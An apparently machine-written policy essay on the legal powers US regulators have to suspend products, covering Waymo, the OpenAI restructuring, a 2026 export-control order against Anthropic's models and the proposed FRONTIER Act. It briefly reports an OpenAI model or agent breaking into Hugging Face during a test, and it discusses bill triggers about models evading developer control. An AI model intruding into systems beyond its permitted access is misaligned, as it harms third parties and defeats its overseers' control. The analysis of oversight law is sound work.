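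Waymo's overall safety record did not prevent the order. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The DMV could accept that figure and still act, because it only had to stop the driving it considered dangerous. The cars continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. A regulator with similarly narrow powers over AI could switch off one capability of a model, such as writing attack code, without deciding whether the whole model did more harm than good.

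The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban remains until Waymo shows that its cars can deal with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

California's rules partly explain why the department is ready to act. They let it limit a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, or require a human in the car, when a full suspension would be excessive. Restrictions normally need 30 days' notice, but the department can impose them immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It must lift a restriction, or even a revocation, once satisfied that the company has addressed the problem.

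According to a California State Assembly paper, only three companies had ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver. The DMV has now suspended one and restricted another. Three companies are far too few to give a reliable rate, but no state has come close to seeking the dissolution of two of the three leading companies in any industry.

Robotaxis are easier to supervise than AI models in one important respect, because they fail on public roads, where police officers and other drivers can see and film them. A lab can train a dangerous model, or use one internally, without outsiders noticing.

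### Why the hearing can come afterwards

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and some kind of hearing first. Courts generally treat a licence that someone needs to earn a living as property. Federal law also normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action.

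To decide how much process the Constitution requires, courts usually apply a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. They weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

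The Court ruled for the government. Officials had relied mostly on written medical reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable, and Eldridge could have a full hearing later and receive back payments if he won.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved a situation closer to an AI emergency. A federal law required inspectors to halt surface mining immediately if it endangered the public or could reasonably be expected to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine owners argued that they were entitled to a hearing first. A lower court agreed that the procedure was unconstitutional, partly because it found the standard too vague and thought five days was too long to wait for an answer to a request for temporary relief.

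The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that protecting public health and safety is one of the oldest justifications for acting before a hearing. He thought the standard was specific enough to control inspectors' discretion, and that mine owners could get review quickly enough. He considered mistakes by inspectors a risk of every regulatory program and no reason to strike down the procedure.

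The law at issue covered threatened harm, so the government need not wait for an injury before acting without a hearing. But the mine inspectors judged physical conditions they could see. An agency that halted an AI model because of a disputed test result would be more likely to make a mistake, and a court would probably want stronger evidence or faster review.

Review must come soon after a suspension order. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

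Modern emergency powers reflect these rulings. A company that receives an immediate order from California's DMV has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days. The order stays in force meanwhile. The DMV's director or an employee the director appoints hears the case, so the review isn't very independent. Aviation has stronger safeguards. Someone whose certificate the FAA suspends in an emergency can ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide within five days whether an emergency exists, and the board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

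A hearing after the fact works best when it can undo the harm of a mistake. Officials can act quickly partly because their orders are temporary. Eldridge could have recovered his lost benefits, and Waymo can put its cars back on freeways, but a court can't easily restore a dissolved corporation whose staff have left and whose assets now belong to someone else.

### What the powers that regulators use have in common

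| Case | Trigger | Harm beforehand | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | No reasonable assurance of safe operation | None | 7 days after a tip | Reopening allowed after two years |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Air-safety emergency | 346 deaths | 3 days after the second crash, over four months after the first | Lifted after 20 months |
| 737-9, 2024 | Unsafe condition likely in similar planes | Minor injuries | 1 day | Flights resumed within about three weeks |
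| Phenformin, 1977 | Imminent hazard to public health | Deaths | 3 months after a petition, plus 90 days to take effect | Permanent withdrawal |
| Undercapitalized banks | Tangible equity at or below 2% of assets | Financial losses | Normally 90 days | Usually a sale to another bank |
| Banks convicted of money laundering | Criminal conviction | Crime already committed | No fixed deadline | Apparently never used to end a charter |
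| Cruise, 2023 | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | One pedestrian injured | 22 days | Driverless permits never restored |
| Waymo, 2026 | Imminent hazard to public safety | None | 6 days after the first November incident | No end date set |

Regulators acted fastest when the trigger was a fact they could check. Only the banking rule uses a formula, but inspectors can also verify that operators were asleep, that a plane is missing bolts or that a car has entered a closed lane. The FAA took longest when it had to judge how a complicated system would behave. Frontier AI has few agreed measurements that could trigger a suspension, though it would be fairly easy to check whether a lab had failed to report an incident or run a required test.

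Most of the orders were also reversible. The irreversible ones still left phenformin patients with other treatments and bank customers with their insured deposits. Users of a suspended AI model could often switch to a competitor's, which might make regulators more willing to act against one lab than the whole industry.

All the agencies that acted quickly had specialist staff and a continuing right to information from the companies they licensed. California's attorney general, by contrast, said he lacked the capacity to investigate Unocal's conduct abroad. But legislatures tend to create expert agencies, inspection rights and graduated penalties together, so it is hard to separate their effects using these cases.

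The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has the same experts and the same access to a bank's books whether it is enforcing capital rules or deciding how to respond to a money-laundering conviction. It has closed many national banks for lack of capital but apparently none over a conviction. Expertise and access therefore don't seem to be enough to make a regulator close a bank when it can act only after a prosecutor obtains a conviction, and when the bank is solvent and its customers still want to use it.

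## What US authorities have done to AI labs so far

AI labs hold no operating authorisation that a regulator could suspend, so US officials who wanted to act against one have had to use laws written for other purposes. After campaigners asked state attorneys general to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the attorneys general used charity law to negotiate conditions on the company's restructuring. OpenAI's models stayed online throughout. In June 2026 the federal government applied export controls to Anthropic, which took its two newest models offline within hours.

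### Why campaigners wanted OpenAI's parent dissolved

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never cover the cost of computing power. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary whose investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profit above the cap.

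In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within four days, and the directors who had reportedly voted to remove him left.

Two months later, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve OpenAI, Inc. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, argued that the for-profit side now seemed to control the nonprofit. Microsoft, the main investor, had offered to hire Altman and everyone else at OpenAI. Employees had threatened to resign while Altman's removal was endangering a lucrative sale of their shares. Weissman reasoned that if profit-seekers could overrule the board, the nonprofit no longer served its purpose.

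Weissman alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, not that its models were too dangerous to run. Under California's nonprofit law, a corporation can be dissolved for failing to carry out its purposes or for persistent and pervasive mismanagement. However, those provisions probably cover only nonprofits chartered in California, and OpenAI, Inc. is chartered in Delaware.

Weissman wrote to Bonta three more times in 2024. He then wrote to both Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, after reports that OpenAI planned to free the for-profit from the nonprofit's control. In that letter, Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, he invoked Delaware's revocation statute, § 284, and argued that OpenAI had misused its corporate powers. This time he also raised safety, noting that the leaders of OpenAI's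 safety team had left and accusing the company of rushing out a voice product with known risks. But he used these complaints as evidence that the board had neglected its mission.

A court would still have had to decide whether the misconduct harmed the public. In the National Rifle Association case, Justice Cohen treated losses to a nonprofit's members and donors as mostly private. OpenAI says its mission is to benefit all of humanity, so a public injury is easier to argue. OpenAI could have replied, as the NRA did, that a court could fix the problem by changing who ran the organisation.

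### The coalition petition and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025 Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and about 60 other leaders of charities, foundations and unions sent California Attorney General Rob Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It asked him to sue to block OpenAI's restructuring, account for everything its nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned, and have all of it transferred to independent charities. The petition did not ask for dissolution, but the effect would have been close to it, since OpenAI, Inc. would have kept its charter and lost its assets.

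The petitioners relied on California's law of charitable trusts, under which a charity holds its assets in trust for the particular purposes it was set up to pursue. They cited a 1977 case in which an appeals court refused to let a hospital corporation spend its assets on medical clinics. The court considered only whether the clinics fitted the corporation's stated purpose, not whether they were a good idea.

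This theory had two advantages over dissolution. First, California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state even if the charity is chartered elsewhere, so Delaware's role mattered less. Second, diverting the assets is itself the wrong, so Bonta would not have needed to meet the public-harm threshold.

The petitioners called the 2019 restructuring "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board kept control of the staff, research and computing resources that moved to the for-profit. But they thought the failed attempt to dismiss Altman showed that this control was not real. They also objected that OpenAI had removed a commitment to open-source research from its stated purpose, and that its latest plan would end any role for the nonprofit in running the business.

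OpenAI had dropped that plan by the time it answered. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025), its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. They argued that the petitioners were therefore trying to stop something nobody was planning. They also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets. They said the nonprofit had received a stake in the subsidiary in 2019 in exchange for the assets it transferred, at a price based on an independent valuation, and still held that stake.

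That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the charity was short-changed, but a weaker one to the claim about control, since a board can own a valuable stake and still be unable to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI pointed out that it had since added independent directors and that nearly all its employees had supported Altman's return. No court has decided which side was right.

### The October 2025 conditions

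Delaware Attorney General Jennings opened her review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with the office of California Attorney General Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. On 27 October 2025 Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The next day Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the revised plan.

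The two officials secured much the same commitments on safety:

- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
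- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all its meetings.

California's agreement with OpenAI gave the state more power to monitor the company afterwards. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. Senior company staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

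The agreement gave neither attorney general the power to stop a model. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit holds that power, and the agreement does not require the committee to use it. The 21-day notice does not apply to model releases. An attorney general could probably go to court if the company ignored an order from the committee, but would have much weaker grounds if the committee approved a dangerous release.

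CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal "full of holes". A lawyer for Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, called it "hastily arranged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Bonta reserved all his rights and made his position depend on OpenAI's information being accurate, which leaves him room to act later.

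The episode gives some support to the idea that officials can win concessions without using their strongest power. But the threat of dissolution probably wasn't the main reason OpenAI made them. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and its lawyers told Bonta that recent investments depended on the restructuring happening soon. An objection from either state could have delayed the plan and put that money at risk. An attorney general has far less leverage over a lab that isn't asking the state for anything.

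### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and later founded a competing AI company. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust by turning the organization into a money-making business. Bonta's office had refused to let him sue in the state's name, so he had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury deliberated for two hours. It did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

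The time limit was three years. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit openly in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until a 2023 investment by Microsoft removed the caps on profit. Ohio's attorney general lost his chance to revoke Standard Oil's charter for a similar reason in 1892. When a company changes gradually, it can be hard to say when the wrong occurred, so someone who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline to sue.

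### What dissolution would have done to OpenAI's models

If a court had dissolved OpenAI, Inc. in 2024, it would have dissolved a nonprofit with reported assets of only about $18.5 million. The business belonged to OpenAI Global, LLC, which an employee share sale valued at $86 billion. The nonprofit controlled that company through another subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC, which existed only to manage OpenAI Global.

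Ending the nonprofit parent's charter would not have ended either subsidiary. The nonprofit would have had time to wind up, and its stake and control rights would have gone to another charity or to a buyer whose payment went to charity. Meanwhile, OpenAI Global could have kept its staff, contracts and model weights, and ChatGPT could have stayed online.

The dissolution would mainly have changed who controlled the models, and the result might have been worse for safety. Weissman wanted the for-profit's investors to pay for the nonprofit's interest, with the money going to foundations that work on AI ethics and safety, which would have protected the charity's wealth. But the for-profit's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and Weissman expected that restriction to disappear, or become easy to remove, once the nonprofit had sold control. If a new charity had instead taken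 over the control rights, its directors could have withdrawn a model they thought unsafe, though the dissolution would not have required them to.

Dissolving the nonprofit today would also threaten its Safety and Security Committee. Unless a court gave a successor the same power over releases, the company would lose its strongest internal check.

A state that wanted to close the business would have to proceed against the operating company. Before October 2025 that company was an LLC, which § 284 did not cover, so Delaware would have had to use the parallel power it used against Backpage. The restructuring, which was meant to settle the attorneys general's concerns, moved the business into a Delaware corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, so § 284 probably covers it now.

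Even then, a buyer could run the same models, and Microsoft would be an obvious candidate. The restructuring gave it a 27% stake in OpenAI, and it has supplied the supercomputers that trained OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

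Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods are separate from its rights to the model weights. Whether it could keep running the existing models would depend on its licence to those models and on how a court treated that licence during the winding up. But Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's entire staff in 2023. With those people, OpenAI's methods and its own data centres, Microsoft could probably build close substitutes fairly soon. To stop a particular model, a court would have to forbid anyone who held the weights from running it.

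### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts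 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally involves. Commerce had used such letters before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the order as the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security called the order's breadth "unprecedented".

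On Friday morning, nobody needed a licence to offer Fable 5. By that evening, Anthropic needed one to serve most of the world and didn't have it. In effect, the government had created an operating authorisation and withheld it.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets an agency impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The second provision was an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians from countries such as France and Canada, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant.

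The harder legal question was whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under a rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US is treated as sending it to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably qualify, but an ordinary user sees only the model's answers, not the weights or the code.

Commerce could argue that a model's answers are enough, because a foreign lab can collect huge numbers of them and use them to train its own model, a process known as distillation. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something already on the export list, such as tools for cyberattacks.

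There are good arguments against both. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. The order also applied to the whole of both models, not to particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

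A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. The Export Control Reform Act makes such challenges harder by exempting decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A challenger would mostly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which probably left the court little to decide.

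### The government's case and Anthropic's objection

In the letter, Commerce did not specify its security concern. The government had learned of a suspected weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides then disagreed about how serious it was.

David Sacks, who had by then left his job as the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a grave problem, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

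Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, that other publicly available models could do the same things, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

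Later tests mostly favoured Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. It also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making both claims.

The government's motives are also open to doubt. Earlier in the year, the administration had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was still in court fighting its exclusion from Pentagon work. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities. These facts don't prove that the order was retaliation, but a process with published standards would have made that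 suspicion easier to test.

### How the controls ended

According to Tech Policy Press, on 26 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

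In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported problem more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, quickly sharing information about misuse and weak safeguards, putting staff and computing power into joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard.

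It isn't clear whether the government required any of these commitments. Anthropic presented them as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

If Sacks's account is right, the government got the fix it had originally asked for in eighteen days, which is an argument for having such a power. But Anthropic also noted that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a weakness justifies action. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a weakness by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. Without a standard like this, the next lab to receive a letter could not predict what would satisfy the government.

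### A slow negotiation and a fast order

| | OpenAI, 2024–2025 | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly 22 months from the first request to the settlement | Order three days after release; models offline within hours |
| Proof | No court tested the allegations | No neutral body tested the evidence before the order |
| Reasons | Conditions published, but no finding on the alleged wrong | No specific security concern in the letter |
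| Review | OpenAI could have contested any suit in court | No prior hearing; an outside company sued after 11 days |
| Reversibility | Dissolution would have been hard to undo | Lifted after 18 days |

The difference in speed came largely from who had to go to court. Bonta or Jennings would have had to sue, prove a breach and persuade a judge that dissolution was justified, and OpenAI could have carried on as before until they won. Commerce only had to send a letter, after which Anthropic had to comply or risk breaking export law. Any court case would have taken place with the models offline.

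The directive was still less drastic than dissolution, because Anthropic kept its charter, staff, model weights and other products. The government could also reverse it with another letter, which probably made officials more willing to issue it. Regulators of aircraft and driverless cars also act before a hearing, but their rules give the company a quick appeal and a standard to argue about. Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order.

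The directive shows that a US government may stop a leading lab's product, even though US governments almost never dissolve companies. We can't estimate how often this will happen from a single order, issued by one administration that was already in a dispute with the company. Commerce's letters are also normally confidential, so other labs could have received milder ones and quietly complied.

Both episodes also depended on unusual facts. The attorneys general could supervise OpenAI closely because a charity owned it, and they had leverage because it wanted to restructure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. The directive shut Fable 5 down completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A lab that could tell could have kept serving Americans under the same order. Export controls are therefore a poor tool against a model that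 endangers people inside the US, whoever is using it.

Neither action stopped a lab from training a model. The directive restricted two finished models, and the OpenAI conditions leave training decisions to the company and its nonprofit. It remains untested whether a US authority would halt a training run, or could do so under existing law. Congress could settle part of that question by creating a single, exclusive procedure, as some bills would.

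### State complaints about dangerous models

State attorneys general have since accused OpenAI of misconduct related more to safety than to its charitable purpose. In June 2026 Florida sued the company under consumer-protection law, seeking damages and an end to what its Attorney General's Office called "deceptive and dangerous practices". The same month, a coalition of states asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

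The most serious complaint came after an OpenAI model or agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. In a joint letter on 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) warned that OpenAI could not control what it had built, and that their residents might face "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". That wording would fit the threatened-harm part of the 1890 sugar trust test. A breach of the law may also have already happened, so a state would not have to rely on predicted harm alone.

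They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of test that had led to the intrusion until it could show that it could run such tests safely. They did not use the letter to threaten the company's charter. Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

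A demand in a letter doesn't bind OpenAI the way a court order would. But although most of these officials can't dissolve a Delaware company, they can enforce their own states' consumer laws against any company that does business there. Enforcing those laws may also be quicker than seeking dissolution, as New York found when it sued Northern Leasing's successors.

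## What AI laws and bills would let a government stop

The June 2026 directive showed that the US government could take a leading AI model offline. But Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) found no clear answer on who should make that decision or what evidence should justify it.

Two proposals for Congress differ on whether the government must go to court before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model immediately, and the developer could contest the order afterwards. A draft bill from Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to convince a federal judge first. Neither proposal is law. State AI laws mostly rely on fines, while the European Union can already require a company to withdraw a model from its market.

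### What would trigger a FRONTIER Act order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

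- gives help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule would exclude thousands of small frauds that criminals committed with a model's help, even if the losses totaled more than $1 billion. The bill also doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a cyberattack that mainly lowered share prices might not qualify.

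Information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere doesn't count either, unless the other source is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion wouldn't have covered Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other public models could do the same things as Fable 5. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a competitor's model is "publicly available", which would take it outside the first item on the list.

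The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is not imminent. A model that can already help someone build a biological weapon arguably poses such a risk before anyone starts building one. Joseph Califano read "imminent hazard" in a similar way when he suspended phenformin in 1977, and a judge accepted his reading. But a judge could decide that Congress meant "imminent" in its everyday sense, and the bill sets no minimum probability that would settle the question.

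The biggest difference from judicial dissolution is that the Secretary could suspend a model even if its developer had followed every rule. The sugar trust test for dissolution requires a company to have breached its legal duties.

However, a model could fail its safety assessment without meeting the trigger. The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed auditor, to check whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Even if the auditor found that the risks outweighed the benefits, the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order unless the risk was also imminent. There is a related complaint in a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*: three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report involve no actual harm, so officials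 would learn a great deal but could act only on large events.

### How an order would run

The Secretary could start the process without a report from an auditor. The steps would be:

1. An auditor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Secretary doesn't have to act on the warning.
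2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this if the risk is too close, but has to explain why in writing.
3. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold one and reach a decision within 30 days of the request.
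4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes earlier.
5. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons.
6. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

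A developer would benefit from requesting its hearing immediately. If it asked on the day the order arrived, the Secretary would have to decide by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse by day 37 unless a final order replaced it. If it waited until day 10, the decision might not come until day 40, and the provisional order could last the full 45 days. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model offline for up to 135 days.

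The order would have to identify the conduct behind the risk "with reasonable particularity" and list the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any fix that would help. Anthropic received no such explanation in the June letter. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions or the risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. But a Secretary who had published no methods would have no assessment to prepare, and provisional orders don't require one.

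The Secretary of Commerce would also hold this power personally. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on each order but couldn't block it. Health secretaries have hardly ever used their similar power over drugs, but Commerce may be less reluctant, given how quickly it sent the June directive.

### What a court could review

Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, could hear a challenge to an order. The court would have to set a timetable within 10 days, and the order would stay in force meanwhile unless the court decided otherwise.

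The judge would ask whether a final order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", which is the usual standard for reviewing a federal agency's decisions. Under this standard, a judge asks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, and may uphold a decision that he or she would not have made. Commerce would therefore start with an advantage in a dispute over how to interpret a difficult test result.

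Provisional orders get much less review. Under the U.S. House text, no court could consider one until the Secretary issued a final order, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse or lifted it early, there would be no final order to challenge. An 18-day shutdown like June's could begin and end under the FRONTIER Act without any judge considering whether the evidence was good enough.

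The bill offers some protection against this. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed, and would have to send each order to congressional committees within three days. At the developer's hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the Secretary would also pick the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision. Only final orders have to be published, so a model might be withdrawn for weeks without the public learning the official reason.

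A developer could argue that a 30-day wait for an in-house hearing falls short of the prompt review that the Supreme Court requires after an emergency suspension. It could point to aviation, where an outside board decides within five days whether an emergency exists.

### Which companies and models an order would reach

A dissolved lab's models could keep running under a new owner. An emergency order would be harder to escape, because it would bind the developer's affiliates, anyone who took over its business, and anyone else who knew of the order and helped evade it.

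A suspension would normally also cover altered versions of the model, such as one the developer had fine-tuned or merged with another. It would include new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which is meant to stop a developer from using distillation to recreate the same abilities under a new name.

The order would probably not stop someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model and was running it alone. Thousands of people might have copies of the published weights, and the order would bind only those who knew about it and were acting together with the developer.

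The Secretary could also issue an order narrower than a full suspension, limited to certain users, uses or means of access, or in force only while a particular safeguard was missing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used similar flexibility in its Waymo order.

The bill expressly covers development, so the Secretary could try to stop a training run, which no US authority is known to have done. The drafting leaves some doubt about when that power begins. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A lab could argue that its partly trained model did not yet meet that definition. The argument might well fail, because Congress would be unlikely to include the word "development" if it meant to cover only finished models, but it could take up time in an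 emergency.

A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A lab earning $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine. The other penalties are harder to ignore, because the US Attorney General could get a court order without proving irreparable harm, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

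### The only federal route

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any restriction imposed another way, and the restriction would be unenforceable.

This clause looks like a response to the June directive, although it might not have prevented that directive. The clause applies only if officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Commerce relied on export-control provisions instead. Officials who wanted to avoid the FRONTIER Act's hearings and deadlines could describe their concern as espionage or foreign access. The developer would then have to prove the officials' real reason, perhaps without seeing the government's internal discussions.

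The clause doesn't bind state officials. A separate section would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI acts as targets. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so Delaware's attorney general could seek to revoke a lab's charter under § 284, and New York could sue a lab for persistent fraud.

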